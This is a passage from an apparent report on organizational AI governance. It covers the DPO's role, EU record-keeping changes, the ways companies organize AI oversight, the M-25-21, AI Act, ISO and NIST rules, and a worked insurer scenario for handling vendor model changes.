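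The conflict-of-interest rule covers only the data protection officer (DPO), so a European company can let its privacy team run AI governance if the DPO stays out of the decisions. This is difficult if the DPO heads the team or is its only member. A chief privacy officer in the US usually has no such restriction and can take full responsibility for the AI, but the company still needs someone else to check it.

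### Lighter rules for records

The EU is loosening the duty to keep records just as organizations might want to build AI inventories on top of them. Organizations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt only if they process personal data no more than occasionally, so the exemption rarely helps. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted to raise the limit to 1,000 employees, except for high-risk activities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). The Council, where national governments vote, must also formally adopt the change. It should do so easily, because the governments' representatives had already confirmed the compromise text on June 26, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026).

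Data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to clarify that an exempt company needs records only for its high-risk activities, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A manufacturer with 600 employees could then stop recording its payroll and customer lists but would still have to record a tool that ranks job applicants. This would save work where mistakes matter least, but if the manufacturer later compiled an AI inventory, it would no longer have a full list of systems to start from and could more easily miss an AI feature added to the payroll program.

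A second proposal, the Digital Omnibus, is further from becoming law. The European Commission's version, proposed in November 2025, would give organizations 96 hours to report a breach and require reports only when the risk to people is high. The member states agreed their own position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position includes a new approach to reporting data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The member states must still negotiate with the Parliament. The Commission's original versions of both proposals left the articles on DPOs unchanged, so the DPO's role looks safer than the records the DPO relies on.

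### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A DPO's work covers only personal data, and a good deal of AI risk doesn't involve personal data. The table is drawn up as if the GDPR applied in every case, although it did not.

| Case | Would it fall within a DPO's job? |
|---|---|
| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Yes, because the system identified people by their faces |
| The insurer's delayed claims | Largely, because the tool uses customers' data, though a slow payment is not a data breach |
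| Air Canada's chatbot | Barely, because the harm came from a wrong statement about fares |
| Deloitte's invented citations | Hardly, because the main problem was a false report |
| A model that sets an insurer's reserves from weather data alone | No |

The last case could cost the insurer more than all the others, and the DPO would have no reason to hear about it. The insurer could make the DPO formally responsible for all AI, but the legal protections would not automatically cover the new work. The GDPR protects a DPO from punishment for data protection work. If the DPO criticized the weather model, the employer could argue that the protection didn't apply because the criticism was an opinion on insurance reserves.

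DPOs may also lack the expertise to judge AI risks. The law requires them to have expert knowledge of data protection, which helps them decide whether the insurer may use a medical report but not whether a 7% referral rate to the fraud queue is too high. Privacy reviews can also miss a change of model. Privacy staff usually assess a system when its purpose or data changes, and both stayed the same when the vendor replaced the insurer's model.

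The comparison holds much better for what someone needs to check other people's decisions. Like a data protection officer, an AI reviewer needs early information, enough time, direct access to top management, and protection from the managers whose tools they question. The EU's AI Act doesn't require organizations to appoint such a person, so a company that wants one has to write these protections into its own rules. The insurer could, for instance, let its head of claims own the sorting tool, have the reviewer report to the board's risk committee, and require that committee's consent to dismiss the reviewer.

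## AI governance functions and how they assign the four tasks

An insurer with one sorting tool can make its head of claims the owner and appoint a reviewer to question that person. An organization with 60 AI use cases across a dozen departments also needs someone to make sure that each use case has an owner, and that the inventory covering all of them has one too. Organizations set up AI governance functions to do this. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (July 2026) found little evidence that any way of organizing these functions consistently works better than the others. Laws and standards mostly leave the choice open, so each organization has to work out what its own arrangement is likely to miss.

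### Five ways to organize the work

| Form | Who has authority | Who has information | Task it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | An executive with an AI budget and access to the chief executive | The AI office, mainly about projects it sponsors | Vendor AI inside ordinary software |
| Wider remit for an existing executive | The head of IT, security, data, privacy or risk | That executive's own department | Incidents unlike the department's usual problems |
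| Cross-functional committee | Often the members' departments, not the committee | The members, each with a part | Vendor changes between meetings |
| Central team with delegates in business units | The central team, for rules and high-risk approvals | The delegates | Provenance of everyday outputs |
| Ownership by business units | The head of each unit | Staff who use the tools | A complete inventory |

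The last column is an inference from how each form works, since nobody has measured it.

Companies usually appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO) to set AI strategy and speed up adoption, according to BSI. HSBC announced its first CAIO in March 2026, and Deloitte's UK firm did so in June. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (Schmitt, 2024) argues that AI creates tensions that existing executives struggle to resolve, but the argument is theoretical. An office built around new projects will know those projects well but may never hear about the button that summarizes medical reports, because nobody proposed it as an AI project.

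An executive who already has staff and a budget can start sooner. Moderna, for example, gave responsibility for AI to an executive who runs both HR and IT. *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* (Gu) describes how AI is drawing security chiefs into privacy work, including vendor oversight and incident response. But people tend to look for the problems they know, so a head of IT or security may overlook honest claims stuck in a queue. Privacy staff may have little experience using AI in their own work, since only 13% of ISACA's respondents said their privacy function uses it.

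A committee can combine what its members know. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 4 skills to look for* (2024) points out that privacy staff are not equipped to spot copyright problems, and that copyright lawyers are not the best judges of risks to personal data. The IAPP describes a council of senior leaders at Mastercard that reviews any AI project that might be high-risk. But a committee that meets once a month can't respond promptly when a model changes. Committees may also be more common than procedures for them to follow. In a survey by the research firm Foundry, cited by BSI, 83% of organizations had or planned an AI steering committee or task force, while 53% had a formal process for approving AI.

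The Canadian telecoms company TELUS has a central team and delegates called "data stewards", whom executives appoint in each part of the business. The stewards receive special training and help their colleagues submit impact assessments. Employees use outside models through a platform that TELUS controls, which should make vendor AI easier to track. But stewards can't check every letter their colleagues write with AI, even if they register all the systems.

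Ownership by business units puts decisions close to the people who see the results. The head of claims, for example, can find out in an afternoon whether the sorting tool is behaving oddly. But no unit has a reason to list the other units' tools, and central guidance can be hard to enforce, as it was at the multinational with more than 50 units.

Large organizations often mix these forms. Mastercard's council works alongside a central team of lawyers, data scientists and policy experts. At Boston Consulting Group, a council and a chief AI ethics officer oversee high-risk uses, and specialists record risks in a tool that lists every internal and client project. Project sponsors can see there how the risks change, which helps them make decisions. The firm built the tool because it found no product on the market that met its needs, but few deployers could afford to do the same.

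### What outside rules require

US federal agencies have the least choice. In April 2025, the Executive Office of the President issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually known by its number, M-25-21. Agencies had 60 days to designate a chief AI officer (CAIO), and the largest had 90 days to convene an AI governance board with members from different functions, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A version of the text published by the ACLU (2025) makes the CAIO responsible for maintaining the agency's AI inventory. Having a CAIO evidently doesn't guarantee a good inventory, since the Small Business Administration's first one was late.

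The memo also requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

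Agencies still seemed to be applying these categories in August 2026. That month, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU's AI Act, however, treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so an employer that copied the American list could overlook a tool that European law regulates closely.

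Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This last duty comes close to meeting the test of ownership, but it covers oversight of one system at a time and does not require an AI officer. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, and they will not cover the insurer's sorting tool even once they apply.

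ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. An organization can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. BSI, which sells such certification, says the standard requires defined responsibilities and accountable leaders but no dedicated AI executive. An organization can also leave out some of the suggested controls if it explains why, so buyers should ask a certified vendor which ones it left out.

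The US standards institute, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, and policies for outside suppliers, while the profile emphasizes content provenance and the disclosure of incidents. Together they cover all four tasks, but each organization must decide who does them. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, and climate change from the framework, so a company should check for a newer edition before copying from it into its own policy.

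| Rule | Status | Role it requires | Tasks it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Apparently still in use in August 2026; binds federal agencies | CAIO, plus a governance board at the largest agencies | Inventory |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | People to oversee each high-risk system | Incidents, and part of overseeing vendor AI |
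| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; BSI still offered training and certification in July 2026 | No specific job, but leaders must assign responsibilities | Data provenance, incidents and suppliers |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary; the White House called for a revision of the framework in 2025 | None | All four |

### Staffing and results

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* gives the most detail on how organizations staff this work, although its survey dates from spring 2024. Of the organizations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance and 39% had an AI governance committee, but very few had a separate department. A few months earlier, the IAPP (2023) reported that 60% of organizations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. Some of those plans may have been delayed, and many respondents probably counted a few privacy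 lawyers with extra duties as a function.

In a report the IAPP published with Credo AI, only 10 of the 671 respondents said their organization would need no more people for AI governance in the next year. Respondents expected to need about ten more on average, but just 8% of organizations were recruiting an AI governance professional. Many must have planned to give the work to existing staff, who already had other jobs. 64% of respondents said their AI governance budget was too small, while 18% said it was sufficient. These answers may overstate the need, because people generally want more money for their own field and Credo AI sells AI governance software. But the gap between the number of people organizations expected to need and the little hiring they were doing suggests a real shortage.

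Putting a more senior person in charge of AI governance doesn't clearly help. Where the most senior person working on it was in the C-suite, 52% of respondents were confident that they could comply with the AI Act, the same share as in the whole survey. Where that person was a senior vice president, 71% were confident. The gap may reflect company size, since small companies more often put a C-suite executive in charge. Confidence is also a poor measure of compliance.

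Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) surveyed more than 600 people about privacy, security, AI and other digital risks together for the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. The IAPP also collected job profiles from January to July for Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, published in September 2026, and sorted the work into policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Many of the jobs overlapped. None of these categories corresponds neatly to keeping an inventory or watching vendors, so a company could hire somebody for each category and still leave both tasks unassigned.

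BSI's conclusion that no form has proved best doesn't rule out that some work better than others. The conclusion also suits BSI's business, because BSI certifies companies against a standard that fits any of the forms. But the IAPP also found no clear best practice, even though it trains and certifies AI governance professionals and so might prefer to recommend a dedicated team.

### Why a link with profit proves little

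BSI cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which oversight by senior leaders was among the practices most associated with higher operating profit from AI. The survey can't show that appointing a senior owner will raise profits, because companies that choose to have senior oversight also differ in other ways.

Suppose a survey covers 100 large companies and 100 small ones, and that having a senior AI owner has no effect on profit. Large companies can afford both better AI and more executives.

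| Companies | Number | Report higher profit from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with an owner | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Large, without one | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Small, with an owner | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Small, without one | 80 | 16 (20%) |

Of the 80 companies with an owner, 34 (42.5%) report higher profit, compared with 36 of the 120 (30%) without one. The entire difference of 12.5 percentage points comes from company size.

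Comparing companies of the same size would solve this problem, but others would remain. Profit may come first, because a chief executive will take more interest in AI once it makes money. The same person often reports both the governance and the profit, and someone who runs a governance program has a reason to think well of its results. A more convincing study would introduce owners in business units at different times, in random order, and compare the units.

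Profit is also the wrong measure for much of this work. The insurer's new model might have saved money by delaying honest claims, at least until customers complained. A company could better judge a governance function by counting the vendor changes tested before they took effect, or by measuring how long each fault lasted.

### One owner or several

Advocates of a single accountable executive want clarity and speed. If a director asks why honest claims are late, one person has to find out. That person can also stop departments from adding too many requirements. Zamudio Lopez, who directs a project office at Santander Bank North America, complains in *Applying the minimization principle to AI governance* of "too many cooks in the kitchen", where several departments add safeguards out of caution and slow the project down. Shared responsibility can therefore produce too many controls on a program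 that summarizes meetings, as well as too few on the fraud queue.

Critics reply that one executive, such as the federal CAIO, may approve a tool and then have to judge its risks. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum* describes M-25-21 as making CAIOs advocates who drive the adoption of lower-risk AI and also mitigate risks. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, the federal chief information officer largely blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement for slow adoption. M-25-21 also lets the CAIO, whom the agency expects to speed up its use of AI, waive a minimum safeguard for a particular use with written reasons.

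An organization can keep the single owner despite this conflict by having one executive approve AI and someone who reports to the board check the approvals, much as a data protection officer would.

A single owner may also take the blame for risks they don't control. In BSI's figures, 31% of chief executives say they are primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk, but the chief executive of a large company is unlikely to read a vendor's release notes. An executive in that position needs staff who read them, and the power to refuse a tool. Writing that power into the job description helps, but the board should also check that the executive has used it, as it would check whether a data protection officer has influence.

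Committees have the opposite problem. They bring in information that no executive has, but each member can assume that another has read the release notes. In the IAPP survey, 41% of respondents who complained that AI governance had no clear mandate worked at organizations with an AI governance committee, so having a committee evidently doesn't settle who is in charge.

A committee's size may not be the problem, since team size made no difference among the online workers described earlier. Letting the chair decide and giving each member a deadline for advice could help more than removing members. A committee is also well suited to questioning an owner about a decision, provided that the committee didn't make it.

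The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. One executive can be accountable for ensuring that every task has a capable owner without personally owning each tool, much as a senior manager at a British bank answers for the model risk framework. The committee can then advise, and each tool's owner can decide. This doesn't settle what happens when the head of claims wants to keep a tool running and the executive wants it off. A cautious company could let either of them restrict the tool but require both to agree before it returns to normal use.

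### The insurer's four tasks, assigned

The insurer could make its chief operating officer accountable for the whole arrangement and assign the tasks as in the table below, which has separate rows for the provenance of data, models and outputs.

| Task | Owner | Source of information | Trigger | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | AI governance manager in the risk function | Purchase requests, IT's update log, expense claims and reports from departments | A purchase or renewal, a new AI feature, a model change or an owner's departure | Internal audit |
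| Overseeing vendor AI (sorting tool) | Head of claims | Vendor's notices and tests on closed claims | Notice of a change, or a contract renewal | AI reviewer, who reports to the board's risk committee |
| Handling AI incidents | Security manager | Alarm on fraud referrals, complaints and staff reports | More than 60 fraud referrals in 1,000 claims, or three complaints about one tool in a week | AI reviewer |
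| Provenance of data | Data manager | Dataset documentation and customers' terms | A new dataset, or a merger of two | Data protection officer |
| Provenance of models | Owner of each tool | Vendor's notices and the inventory | A change of version | Internal audit |
| Provenance of outputs | Head of customer communications | Automatic log in the letter-writing software | A new template, or a complaint about a letter | AI reviewer, who reads a sample |

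Each owner also needs some authority. The AI governance manager can hold up a purchase until the tool has an inventory entry. The head of claims can postpone a model change or switch off the sorting tool. The security manager can limit any tool for two days without permission, but the tool's owner decides on any longer shutdown. The data manager can block the use of a dataset, and the head of customer communications can have IT change the letter-writing software.

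In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan recommends connecting each use case to an owner, a risk assessment and the evidence behind its approval. The insurer can do this with two links in each inventory entry. The reviewer can then see what the head of claims knew when approving the tool.

The reviewer could borrow checks from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. An assessor from outside the team then interviews each person about whether they did their part, and examines the data and results. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They call their findings early evidence and do not try to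 show that a better process causes better results. An outside assessor may lack access to important data, so the insurer's contract with the vendor should allow the reviewer to see test results.

### The model change again

Suppose the vendor gives 30 days' notice of the model change that caused the original delays. The contract requires the vendor to send the notice to the head of claims and copy the AI governance manager. The manager searches the inventory for the old model and finds that the writing assistant runs on it too, so HR and the head of customer communications learn that their tool may also change soon.

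An analyst in claims runs closed claims through both versions and finds that most of the extra claims the new version flags were honest. The head of claims uses the contractual right to stay on the old version and asks the vendor for an explanation. The reviewer also gets the test results. No customer waits, and even if the test takes the analyst a full week at $40 an hour, it costs $1,600. In the scenario without an owner, about 330 customers waited, which would have cost $66,000 at $200 each.

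This depends on the vendor sending the notice, the head of claims reading it, the analyst running the test and someone acting on the result. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 81% of the time, so the table also includes an alarm. If the alarm catches 90% of the remaining cases within three days, and somebody answers it, only about 2% of such changes go unhandled. If the vendor refuses to give notice, the insurer has only the alarm.

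Some changes would still be hard to catch. A new model might flag the same 4% of claims but choose different customers. The alarm wouldn't go off, and the analyst would find the problem only by comparing the two versions claim by claim. Another new model might send fraudulent claims for quick payment. A head of claims whose bonus depends on processing speed might welcome the faster payments, so the reviewer should see the results before the switch, not at the end of the year. The head of claims also needs a deputy, because a vendor may release an update while the head is on holiday.

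### What a small organization can drop

Smaller and newer organizations are less likely to have AI governance functions. BSI reports that 16% of small and medium-sized businesses have an AI governance program, compared with 34% of large ones. Among organizations less than five years old, 41% have a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, compared with 63% of more established ones.

An insurance brokerage with 15 employees and five AI tools doesn't need a CAIO, a committee, delegates or a certificate. Its inventory needs only a shared page with each tool's name, purpose, owner, vendor and model, which the office manager can update by asking everyone at a staff meeting which AI they have used that month. Zamudio Lopez calls fitting the controls to the risks of each use "governance minimization". A program that summarizes meetings might need only an entry in the inventory, while one that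 recommends insurance policies to customers needs regular checks of its recommendations.

The brokerage should name a person who can switch off each tool, name a deputy, and keep one phone number for reporting problems. Vendors' notices should go to that person, not to a general mailbox. Anyone who uses AI to write something should say so to the colleague who approves it. These habits take perhaps an hour or two a month, and the main difficulty is remembering them.

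The brokerage can't drop its legal duties. Article 26 has no general exception for small deployers, so if the brokerage operates in the EU and uses a tool that ranks job applicants, from December 2027 it will have to assign a competent person to oversee that tool.

A firm this small will be most tempted to cut the independent check, because its owner probably chose the AI tools, uses them and answers for them. The firm doesn't need a full-time reviewer. An IT consultant who didn't sell it any of its AI, or the owner of another brokerage in return for the same favor, could spend a morning there twice a year reading the list, trying a few real cases and asking when somebody last switched something off.
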